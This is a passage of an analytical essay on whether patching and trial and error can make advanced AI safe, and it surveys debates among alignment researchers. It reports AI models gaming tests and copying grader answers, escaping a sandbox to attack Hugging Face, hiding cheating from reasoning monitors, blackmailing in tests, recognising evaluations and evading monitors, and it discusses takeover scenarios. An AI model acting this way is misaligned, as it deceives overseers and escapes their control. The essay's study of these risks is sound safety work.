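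The other source is the complexity of what people want. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely intricate, and the boundary between good and bad plans is probably worse. Maximizing a simple stand-in for human values, such as smiling or pleasure, therefore leads to an outcome people don't want, and each patch leads to a different unwanted outcome.

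Arbital warns that anything developers had to patch repeatedly at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one, though it does not claim that patch-resistant problems are unsolvable. As a remedy, it favours listing the kinds of plan a system may use instead of the kinds it may not. This is safer, but the system could not use a good plan of a kind that nobody had thought to list.

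### Learning the rule behind the patches

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners add the patch "don't break any white vases", but the robot then breaks a blue vase and, after the next patch, a red one. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, which is that it should not break vases at all. Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light.

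Armstrong then asks whether a system could infer from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it must not imprison small children. This would be much harder, and he leaves the question open. He also worries that the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

One reader commented that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" is a simpler rule than any account of what they value. Today's developers train models on examples, which is closer to Armstrong's proposal than to a list of penalties. The experiments on Claude's blackmail showed that a correction can generalise widely or hardly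 at all, depending on the examples.

### What fifty patches achieve

Some invented numbers show why the type of search matters so much. Suppose that a system can choose among a million plans, and that 1,000 unacceptable ones score higher than the best acceptable one. Suppose also that every patch gives each remaining unacceptable plan a 5 percent chance of removal. After *n* patches, the expected number left is

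1,000 × 0.95^*n*,

which is about 77 after 50 patches.

A system that picked plans at random would now fail 92 percent less often, but one that always picks the top-scoring plan would still fail every time, because the best of the 77 remaining unacceptable plans scores higher than every acceptable one. It takes about 135 patches to bring the expected number of unacceptable plans down to one. Even then, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives, and getting that chance below 1 percent takes about 225 patches.

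Real systems fall between these extremes, since none can examine every possible plan. The table gives the failure rate of a system that draws some number of plans at random from the million and picks the best.

| Plans considered | No patches | 50 patches | 135 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 54% | 1% |
| All 1,000,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

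Patching works very well against a weak search, so developers who test a system with a weak search and release it with a stronger one will overestimate its safety. After 50 patches, the failure rate might be 0.8 percent in the laboratory and 54 percent in use.

The most important assumption is that the patches remove plans without correcting the score. If training changed the score so that an acceptable plan scored highest, the system would stop failing however hard it searched. A second assumption is that no new bad plans appear. If growing capability added 50 for every patch, the number would stay at about 1,000.

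The assumption that each patch removes a fixed share of the remaining bad plans favors the developers, because starting with ten times as many bad plans would require only 45 more patches. If each patch removed only the plan that had caused trouble, they would need 999 patches to get from 1,000 bad plans down to one.

A structural fix can save much of this work. If 990 of the 1,000 plans depend on an internet connection, disconnecting the system removes them all at once. Reducing the expected number from the remaining ten to one then takes about 45 patches, compared with 135 when starting from 1,000.

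The essay *Chaining the evil genie* is optimistic about such sums. It argues that every AI will be fallible, so each added constraint should make some difference. Suppose the chance that an AI overpowers people is 99 percent with its first goal, 90 percent after one added constraint and 80 percent after the next. Adding constraints would then be a kind of debugging, and developers would only have to keep going. The table supports this in its upper rows, but in the bottom row the first 50 patches achieve almost nothing. The essay's percentages are invented, as are the ones here, so whether the argument holds depends on how thoroughly real systems search.

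### How often models game their tests

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. Developers and outside testers now see it regularly. In its hacking tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks a model to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system while keeping to set rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model AISI checked for cheating broke the rules in some runs, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

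A set-up mistake made one of the institute's tasks impossible. The model kept trying, and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Across developers, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and it concluded that how companies train a model matters a good deal.

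Blocking a shortcut often works. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step tasks that offered chances to cheat. In one task, which required picking out certain entries from a large log, OpenAI's o3 found the grading software's answer file and copied the answers. After Thaman removed access to the file, o3 did the work honestly instead of finding another shortcut. Across all the models and tasks, closing off shortcuts reduced cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

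Thaman then made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, and all 13 models cheated more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's cheating rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks reached 1.8 and 1.2 percent, though either increase alone could be due to chance. An optimiser would behave this way, because shortcuts become relatively more attractive as honest work gets harder. Thaman expects blocking shortcuts to help less as models get better at finding subtle ones.

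In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine newer models 20 hard problems from three large open-source programs. Each problem's solution had been published in a later version of the program, but Gui removed the later versions and cut off the network, so the models could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. Models typically began honestly, but when they got stuck they searched the program's history, then the raw storage behind it, and then the rest of the disk. When these searches failed, some went back to working out the solution. The two problems for which no model looked for the answer were among the easiest.

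Gui counted some searches of ordinary system folders as cheating, but a programmer might look there for honest reasons, so Gui may have overstated the amount of cheating. Gui found no cheating by Claude Opus 4.8. But Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that in June the coding company Cursor had reviewed 731 runs by the same model on a public test, and judged that 63 percent of its successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Perhaps the model takes answers that are easy to find but does not search for hidden ones.

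Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one model cheated in 80 percent of runs, both with and without a request not to cheat, and in 95 percent when asked to use methods the task's designer would have intended. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports much better results with three openly available models. An instruction to build an original solution drastically reduced their shortcuts and hardly affected their ability to solve problems, though the paper warns that no instruction can replace strict isolation.

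Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involved no code. Every model they tested exploited loopholes at a noticeable rate in most of the settings. The countermeasures they tried at the time of use reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

Cheating can also make a test's results unreliable. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of software tasks that the model could complete about half the time. METR (2026) reported that the estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. It ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR trusted neither figure.

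*SpecBench* (2026) found that, in one respect, reward hacking fell as capability rose. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if it always grew with capability. The study gave coding agents 30 large programming projects with visible and hidden tests. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores also grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Some of that gap may be unfinished or faulty work rather than gaming, since an honest programmer's code can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones.

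### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. There they obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out. The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI said the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*).

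Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later examined the records and found that about 1,200 agents, each working in a separate environment, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since shut down.

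The events shortly before the attack most closely resemble Arbital's story. By Rogero's account, the models had been misusing one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months when that system crashed in early July. OpenAI withdrew the access the models had gained, patched the vulnerabilities they had used and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The patches had closed particular routes but left the models' incentive to score highly on the test unchanged.

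Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded and which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has a position to defend. But much of this account comes from a talk by OpenAI's own staff. Jackson and Ford also report that teams inside OpenAI had noticed some of the activity in late May and again in late June, so the failure was partly one of management. A fuller inquiry might change this account, because the outside investigation had three researchers and six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and OpenAI decided which records they could see.

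An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch such escapes, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, said the test environment was never truly sealed because the models could still reach a service for downloading software, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Physical disconnection would be a structural fix for this kind of escape, but it would make the models harder to test on realistic work.

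OpenAI also changed its models, and GPT-6 Astra passed a test the company built after the incident to check whether models stay within their permitted scope. This correction goes further than a barrier if it changed what the model tries to do. Most of the evidence on test-gaming concerns barriers and instructions, which do not change a model's training, so it is weaker evidence about whether training can remove the tendency to game tests.

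### Malware authors adapt too

Optimists can object that virus writers also studied each new defence and worked round it, and defenders still kept the damage tolerable. They can argue that the internet would have collapsed long ago if such adaptation made patching hopeless.

The objection does show that an opponent that adapts can still lose. But virus writers were like the cases in the upper rows of the table. They had limited time, and most wanted money or attention, which they could get from the easiest targets. This is one reason attackers exploit so few of the vulnerabilities that researchers publish. A system that searched well and never tired could try far more of them. Virus writers were also not much more skilled than the people who analysed their programs, whereas AI developers may one day have to anticipate plans that no person would think of.

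A virus writer is an outsider who has to break into software that has no aims of its own. With AI, the system that developers are patching is also the one searching for ways round the patches, and it may already have the access that an outsider would need to steal.

That closeness also helps the defenders, because AI developers can retrain the searcher itself and use other models to search for loopholes first.

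Patches also did less to control malware than the objection assumes, because broader measures such as firewalls provided much of the lasting protection. New antibiotics arrive slowly, and bacterial resistance has stayed ahead of them. Both histories suggest that defenders do well against an adapting hazard when they can block whole groups of routes at once or respond much faster than the hazard changes.

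### Does AI need a security mindset?

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers should learn from how the best security engineers work. In a 2017 dialogue, he distinguished "ordinary paranoia" from a "security mindset". A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts the file and guards the key. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password, which is enough to check a login but makes a well-chosen password hard to recover. Because this structural fix leaves no file of passwords to guard, it relies less than the first programmer's fix on imagining each possible attack.

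Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI search puts unusual stress on a design. The highest-scoring plan may exploit a flaw that ordinary use would hit once in a million times. He therefore wants developers to have a positive reason to believe a system is safe, not just a long list of corrected failures. He does not assume that the AI will hate its makers. He would prefer a system that never looks for ways to defeat its safeguards, but he thinks that is very hard to build.

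Quintin Pope, who later wrote with Nora Belrose that AI is easy to control, answered him in March 2023. Pope sees no reason to use computer security as the model, because most fields are unlike it. He thinks raising children is a better comparison for training AI, and that a parenting book on how to guarantee that children end up with exactly the right goals would be a bad one.

Pope thinks the main difference is that security engineers face an opponent and people who train models do not. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time stays at 99 percent, because nothing in the training procedure is searching for ways to defeat it. Pope accepts that users look for prompts that make models misbehave, but ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak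 itself. People will also act badly under enough pain or hunger, and they are still decent if they try to avoid such situations.

Pope grants that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, but denies that this makes today's training a contest with one. The distinction is fair, but the 99 percent figure isn't enough to show that the method is nearly good enough. If one trained model in a hundred turns out badly, that depends on what that model can do.

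When the attackers are human, the record supports Yudkowsky. In a talk quoted by Willison (2024), Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI, recalls that researchers wrote thousands of papers on images altered to fool a classifier and found very few defences that worked. Pope could accept this, since the adversaries were the people altering the images.

Evidence from training is harder to reconcile with Pope's argument. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning, and penalised the second model in training when its reasoning mentioned cheating. As Rogero recounts, the penalised model learned to keep cheating while leaving the intention out of its reasoning. Training strengthened whatever scored well, and cheating without mentioning it scored well. Training can therefore arrive at a nearest unblocked strategy even if the model never plans to evade anything.

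The most successful remedy Rogero describes is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting loopholes, known as reward hacking, is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit them, but it does not also learn to disobey. Anthropic found that this greatly reduced the wider bad behaviour that can follow from reward hacking. Researchers do not fully understand why it works, and later tests found gaps in it.

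### Are today's models optimisers in the relevant sense?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments on Arbital's article. He agreed that a system told to maximise one thing, with penalties for the bad solutions people happen to think of, "looks totally doomed", so he did not expect sensible people to build one. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano had proposed systems that choose the actions a human overseer would approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these would maximise something once somebody worked out the details.

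The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, also blames the design. A system that searches for the plan with the highest grade has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner doubts that anyone will make a grader that cannot be fooled. But he thinks the problem comes from building systems around a grader, which developers can avoid, rather than from alignment itself.

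Pope argued that language models are not built that way, because training makes a model good at predicting text without giving it the goal of making text predictable. When a prompt told models that they could influence which texts went into their future training, they did not simply choose the most predictable ones.

This described the models of early 2023 better than it describes current ones. Developers now also train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that shared a design and their original training text. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9 percent of cases and the other in 0.6 percent. Their later training differed in other ways too, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning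 substantially increased the exploitation of loopholes. In another experiment, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave versions of o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more strongly as training went on. That counts against Pope's claim that training almost never produces a system that aims at its own training objective.

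Gui instead reads the cheating as a "learned shortcut", not a sign of intelligence. On this view, models trained on badly prepared programming problems often found the answers in the project's history and learned to look there. The similar commands that different models used fit this explanation. The July incident fits it less well, because the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and switched to a new route within days of losing an old one.

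The two explanations predict different behavior. If a model looks for hidden answers out of habit, it should stop after enough training on problems where looking never helps. A model that searches should give up the routes that no longer help in training but, on a sufficiently hard problem, try one that its training never covered. Gui's sealed environment cannot show which explanation is right, because the models entered it only after training.

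## What if a failure stays hidden or cannot be undone?

OpenAI could respond to the attack on Hugging Face because it learned what its models had done and because the damage was limited. Trial and error requires both conditions. An *irretrievable failure* is one that makes further correction impossible.

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that people cannot manage the worst dangers by trial and error. Their habits for dealing with risk come from car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and wars, which happened many times and always left survivors. An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or to drastically and permanently limit its potential. Bostrom calls the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for such risks. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything went wrong.

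His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They checked this by calculation, because if it had happened, nobody would have survived to learn from the test.

Strictly speaking, Bostrom's claim covers only the final disaster. People might still learn a great deal from smaller failures of the same technology, and most of the later argument about AI is over how much they can learn.

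### How trial and error breaks down

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this method works for AI, people will probably survive, so researchers who want to improve the odds should study the cases where it fails. Two such cases are well known. An AI might suddenly become much more capable, or it might deliberately deceive its developers. Wentworth is more interested in failures that require neither.

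The simplest case is a hidden problem. Suppose a software executive, tired of error messages, pays programmers a bonus when fewer messages appear on the company's dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also find it easy to make the software fail without showing a message. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and after a while nobody can see what needs fixing.

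Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings works the same way. Training removes the bad answers that raters catch, but it also reinforces any that look good to them, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This happened when OpenAI experimented with penalizing a model for mentioning cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The flattery in GPT-4o is a more mixed example, because it got past OpenAI's tests but did not stay hidden for long.

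People can also miss a problem because they never ask about it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that could power a house. The design works, and the person publishes it. However, a simple change turns the generator into a bomb. The AI would have said so if anyone had asked, but years of running the generator safely at home would not have revealed the danger.

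If we ask the AI which questions to ask, we still have to judge whether its answer is right. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making a strange powder. One adviser warns that it will explode, and another claims that it lets people see distant places. The lord can't tell who is right without learning a lot of chemistry or mixing explosives himself.

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as his historical example because no short laboratory trial would have revealed its harm. The example is imperfect, since Hamilton and Henderson foresaw the harm in 1925.

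The last kind of failure concerns goals, and Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano. A campaigner can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe. Bob can't use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Engineers in most fields know what they are trying to build, but alignment researchers also have to work that out.

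Humanity has survived even though large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time. Wentworth attributes this to how hard it was to wipe out the human species with the abilities people had in the twentieth century.

One reader objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. Human ratings fix some problems and hide others, so the method could work well, badly or anywhere in between. If survival requires it to work better than some threshold, more research on ratings might be enough to get it there. Wentworth replied that such borderline cases are rare, because companies already fix the faults that customers and engineers notice and so will probably fix anything that more of the same work would fix. He also expected trial and error to fail for advanced AI with a probability close to 1. His examples cannot support that figure, because they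 describe how the method can fail but not how often it does.

Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, shares Wentworth's pessimism but not his certainty. Harms imagines a very careful team whose AI is already roughly *corrigible*, meaning that it mostly lets people correct it or switch it off. The team then tries to make it fully so. Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project with a probability of 25 percent, deception with 50 percent, and confusion about what corrigibility really is with 70 percent. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

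0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = about 11 percent.

Wentworth answered that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but cannot directly reward the search. Harms compared the AI to a student who keeps passing algebra tests. An examiner can look for hidden devices, leave the room and set harder questions, and if the student still passes, it eventually becomes silly to deny that the student knows algebra. The comparison works better for skills than for motives. A student who cannot do algebra will eventually fail a hard enough test, but a capable, dishonest student can pass an honesty test by working out what the examiner wants to see.

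### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Even if trial and error would find a solution eventually, people may not get enough attempts. Yudkowsky made this the centre of his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. With unlimited retries, he thought, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he uses three historical cases to argue that good preparation does not turn a problem of this kind into an ordinary one. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

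The first is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Because nobody could go and repair it, its designers had made it possible for controllers to change the software by radio. On 11 November 1982 the controllers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that might have undone the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

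In the case of Viking 1, a patch cut the radio link that controllers needed to send further patches. Yudkowsky argues that the link let controllers correct many errors, but the lander was still out of physical reach, so an error in the link itself was final. One reader replied that more careful checks on Earth would have caught the mistake before the patch was sent. That is probably true, although many final mistakes look avoidable afterwards. Viking 1 had also lasted far longer than the 90 days its designers had planned for, so the case shows the value of preparation at least as much as its limits.

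NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and permanently lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the flight and collected in the pipes. Starting the propulsion system then probably set off an explosion.

The engineers had advantages that AI developers lack. They knew the relevant physics almost exactly, had flown earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. NASA could not recover the spacecraft, but it put copies of several of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which launched in 1996 and succeeded. Yudkowsky grants that humanity survived the failure and could learn from it, but he worries that a failure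 with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French commanders defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell within six weeks. Yudkowsky points out that the invasion was gradual, in that one unit crossed the border after another, but France could hardly rebuild its defences between the first and the second.

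Several readers corrected this history. One, relying on the military historian Bret Devereaux, pointed out that the Line was meant to steer a German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. The forts did what their planners wanted, but the army then lost the battle. Another commenter answered that French war games had exposed the danger in the Ardennes, but the high command had dismissed it.

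These corrections weaken the familiar picture of generals who had prepared for the previous war. France still had no second attempt, but if the war games did expose the weakness, it lost the war through a fault that testing had revealed and nobody had corrected.

### What survivable failures can teach

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, pointed out that every war gives both sides a single try, and that in the Maginot example Germany's try succeeded. To win a war, a country only has to make fewer bad mistakes than its opponent. So having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. Byrnes thinks the danger comes from two further things, how difficult the task is and how much safe tests differ from the real event. He agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning a superintelligence is very difficult, but that claim needs a separate argument.

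The same reasoning applies to an AI that tries to seize power. It could not rehearse against the real world either, and if the attempt failed, people might discover it and switch the system off. This is a real advantage for the defenders, but a smaller one than it first appears:

- People could lose even if the AI did too, for example if it released a pathogen and then failed to take control.
- An AI whose first plan failed unnoticed could try another.
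- A few clumsy attempts that hurt nobody might persuade people that the danger was exaggerated, while later systems learned from the record.

Byrnes doubts that one failed takeover would bring any lasting protection against the next. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports that doubt, since its staff had early warnings but these did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

In a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often slides between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted that some failures would be final but expected ordinary research and development to teach people a lot before then. Yudkowsky denies having made the second claim, and the text mostly supports him. *AGI Ruin* grants that people can gather "all sorts of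 information" from weaker systems, but it is extremely pessimistic about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones, so Christiano's summary exaggerates its position.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that developers might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from the attempt. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right first time, as they did with the moon landing. They usually do so by practising in similar enough conditions with less at stake. Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface two months before Apollo 11 touched down. For Carlsmith, the central worry about AI is that developers may have no rehearsal that close to the real thing.

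Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, he restated his position that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that earlier work with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. He thinks how much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. He also thinks Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons to expect this work to help.

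By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, and Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps. He says that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without it. One commenter compared the dispute to a conversation between two people with a painting business, in which one asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent and the other explains that selling paintings brings in money. The two sides still disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to a system that could kill them.

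### How much carries over

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in the same comments that being a "first try" is a matter of degree. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is hardly a first try, while launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much one. A try is *critical* if its failure would be unacceptable, regardless of how much of a first try it is.

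Yudkowsky places superintelligence far towards the dangerous end on both counts. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that a more intelligent system has options a weaker one lacked, so new faults may appear and old ones may return after a patch seemed to fix them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, finds no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could be fatal. If progress is smoother, improving each generation with the help of the last could remain useful.

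Smooth progress helps only if we can learn about each step from the one before it. Byrnes returns to the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb with a tenth of the planned yield, then one with a fifth, would not have made the full-sized test safe. Anyone reassured by gradual progress in AI needs to explain what we can learn about later systems from earlier ones. That is easy for faults that appear at every level of ability, such as inventing sources or flattering users, but much harder for a fault that appears only when a system is capable enough to benefit from it.

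A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that a powerful new system would have 20 dangerous faults, that developers correct every fault their tests reveal, and that each fault left uncorrected has a 10 percent chance of being fatal. If tests reveal a share *r* of the faults, the chance of survival is

0.9^(20 × (1 − *r*)).

If tests reveal 90 percent of the faults, two are left, and the chance of survival is 0.9^2, or 81 percent. If they reveal half, ten are left, and the chance falls to 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The table also gives results for less deadly and more deadly faults.

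| Share of faults that tests reveal | Faults left | Survival if each is fatal with chance 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.0001% |
| Half | 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| Three quarters | 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 90 percent | 2 | 98% | 81% | 25% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 20 faults each have an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone, tests that help developers find and fix half of them raise the chance of survival from 12 to 35 percent. An optimist could then call the tests enormously valuable while a pessimist said that everyone would probably die, and both would be right, as in much of the dispute over trial and error.

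The table also shows that the odds depend on how often a fault would be catastrophic, as well as on the share of faults revealed. The first column of results applies to people who think a typical fault would cause a scandal or a recall, and only rarely a catastrophe. In that column, even poor testing leaves fairly good odds. The last column applies to Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is much more likely.

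His own reasoning suggests where a figure of one half could come from. One problem he expects is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, he writes, then about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. He makes clear that this is a guess about the order of events, and he allows that developers could cause some late problems early to study them. Researchers have already done this on a small scale, for example by deliberately training models to misbehave, but they can do it only for problems that somebody has thought of.

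Having to succeed at several critical tries is riskier than having to succeed at one. Marks expects a limited number of rounds before people either suffer a catastrophe or hand over to AI systems that can manage the problem from then on. Kokotajlo also expects several rounds, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. If each round carries the 19 percent risk from the better case above, the chance of surviving three rounds is 0.81^3, or 53 percent, and the chance of surviving ten is 12 percent. If people learn fast enough to halve the risk after each round, the chance of surviving them all never falls below about 67 percent, however many there are. How fast people learn between rounds can therefore matter more than the result of the first round.

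The model's weakest assumption is that tests find each fault independently of the others. A single fault could hide many more. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the new system recognises tests and behaves well only in them, and that this reduces the share of faults revealed from 90 percent to half. The chance of survival is then

0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 35 = about 72 percent.

### Models that recognise a test

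Kokotajlo sees a huge difference between AI and nearly every other branch of engineering, because rockets and cars do not try to work out whether someone is testing them. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. Nobody can inspect how this variable affects the rest of the program.

Something close to this happened at Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with this software before American regulators exposed the practice in 2015. Researchers in West Virginia had found the difference between test and road emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the open road. The case supports the worry, because official tests missed the fault for years,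 and it also shows a remedy, which is to measure behaviour in real use. But the software could not detect the researchers' equipment and adapt to it, and the fault could not stop anyone from investigating.

Language models can often recognise a test without being programmed to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Recognising a test also seems to affect behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in about 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test.

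That comparison is not a proper experiment, because whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected what it did next. Anthropic's researchers later came closer to one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they weakened the internal patterns that appear when it recognises a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Part of its improvement in simulated workplace tasks could therefore have come from recognizing the simulation, and the scores alone don't show how much.

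Models can recognise a test without plotting anything, because their training text includes a great deal about AI tests and many tests are obviously contrived. Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score highly on a test, and people caught them partly because they left so many traces. This fits Marks's hope that people will see misbehaviour before AI systems can hide it well.

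If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even for innocent reasons, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about what it will do elsewhere. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and a model that can never be sure whether it is being tested has to behave well in real situations too. But developers can't convincingly fake everything. Yudkowsky compares the problem to finding out whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. A thief who wanted the billion would return the ten. No test can safely offer an AI a real opportunity to take over the world, and a sufficiently capable AI may be able to tell a real opportunity from a staged one.

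Kokotajlo sees two ways to make the first critical try less dangerous. Very realistic tests make it less of a first try, and layers of monitoring and other safeguards make it less critical, because a failure would no longer be fatal. Carlsmith similarly wants to avoid ever putting a single AI system in a position to take over.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) builds a strategy on the second approach. Developers would assume they might build a misaligned model and prioritize safeguards for catching and correcting it, even if nobody has solved alignment in general. This aim is more modest than getting every model right the first time, but it could achieve a lot. In the earlier table, moving from the 10 percent column to the 1 percent column raises survival from 35 to 90 percent, even when tests miss half of the faults. However, the safeguards would have to keep working after the model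 had failed. Viking 1 lost its antenna by accident, whereas a misaligned model could have reasons to disable its safeguards.

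## Will the fixes be made and applied in time?

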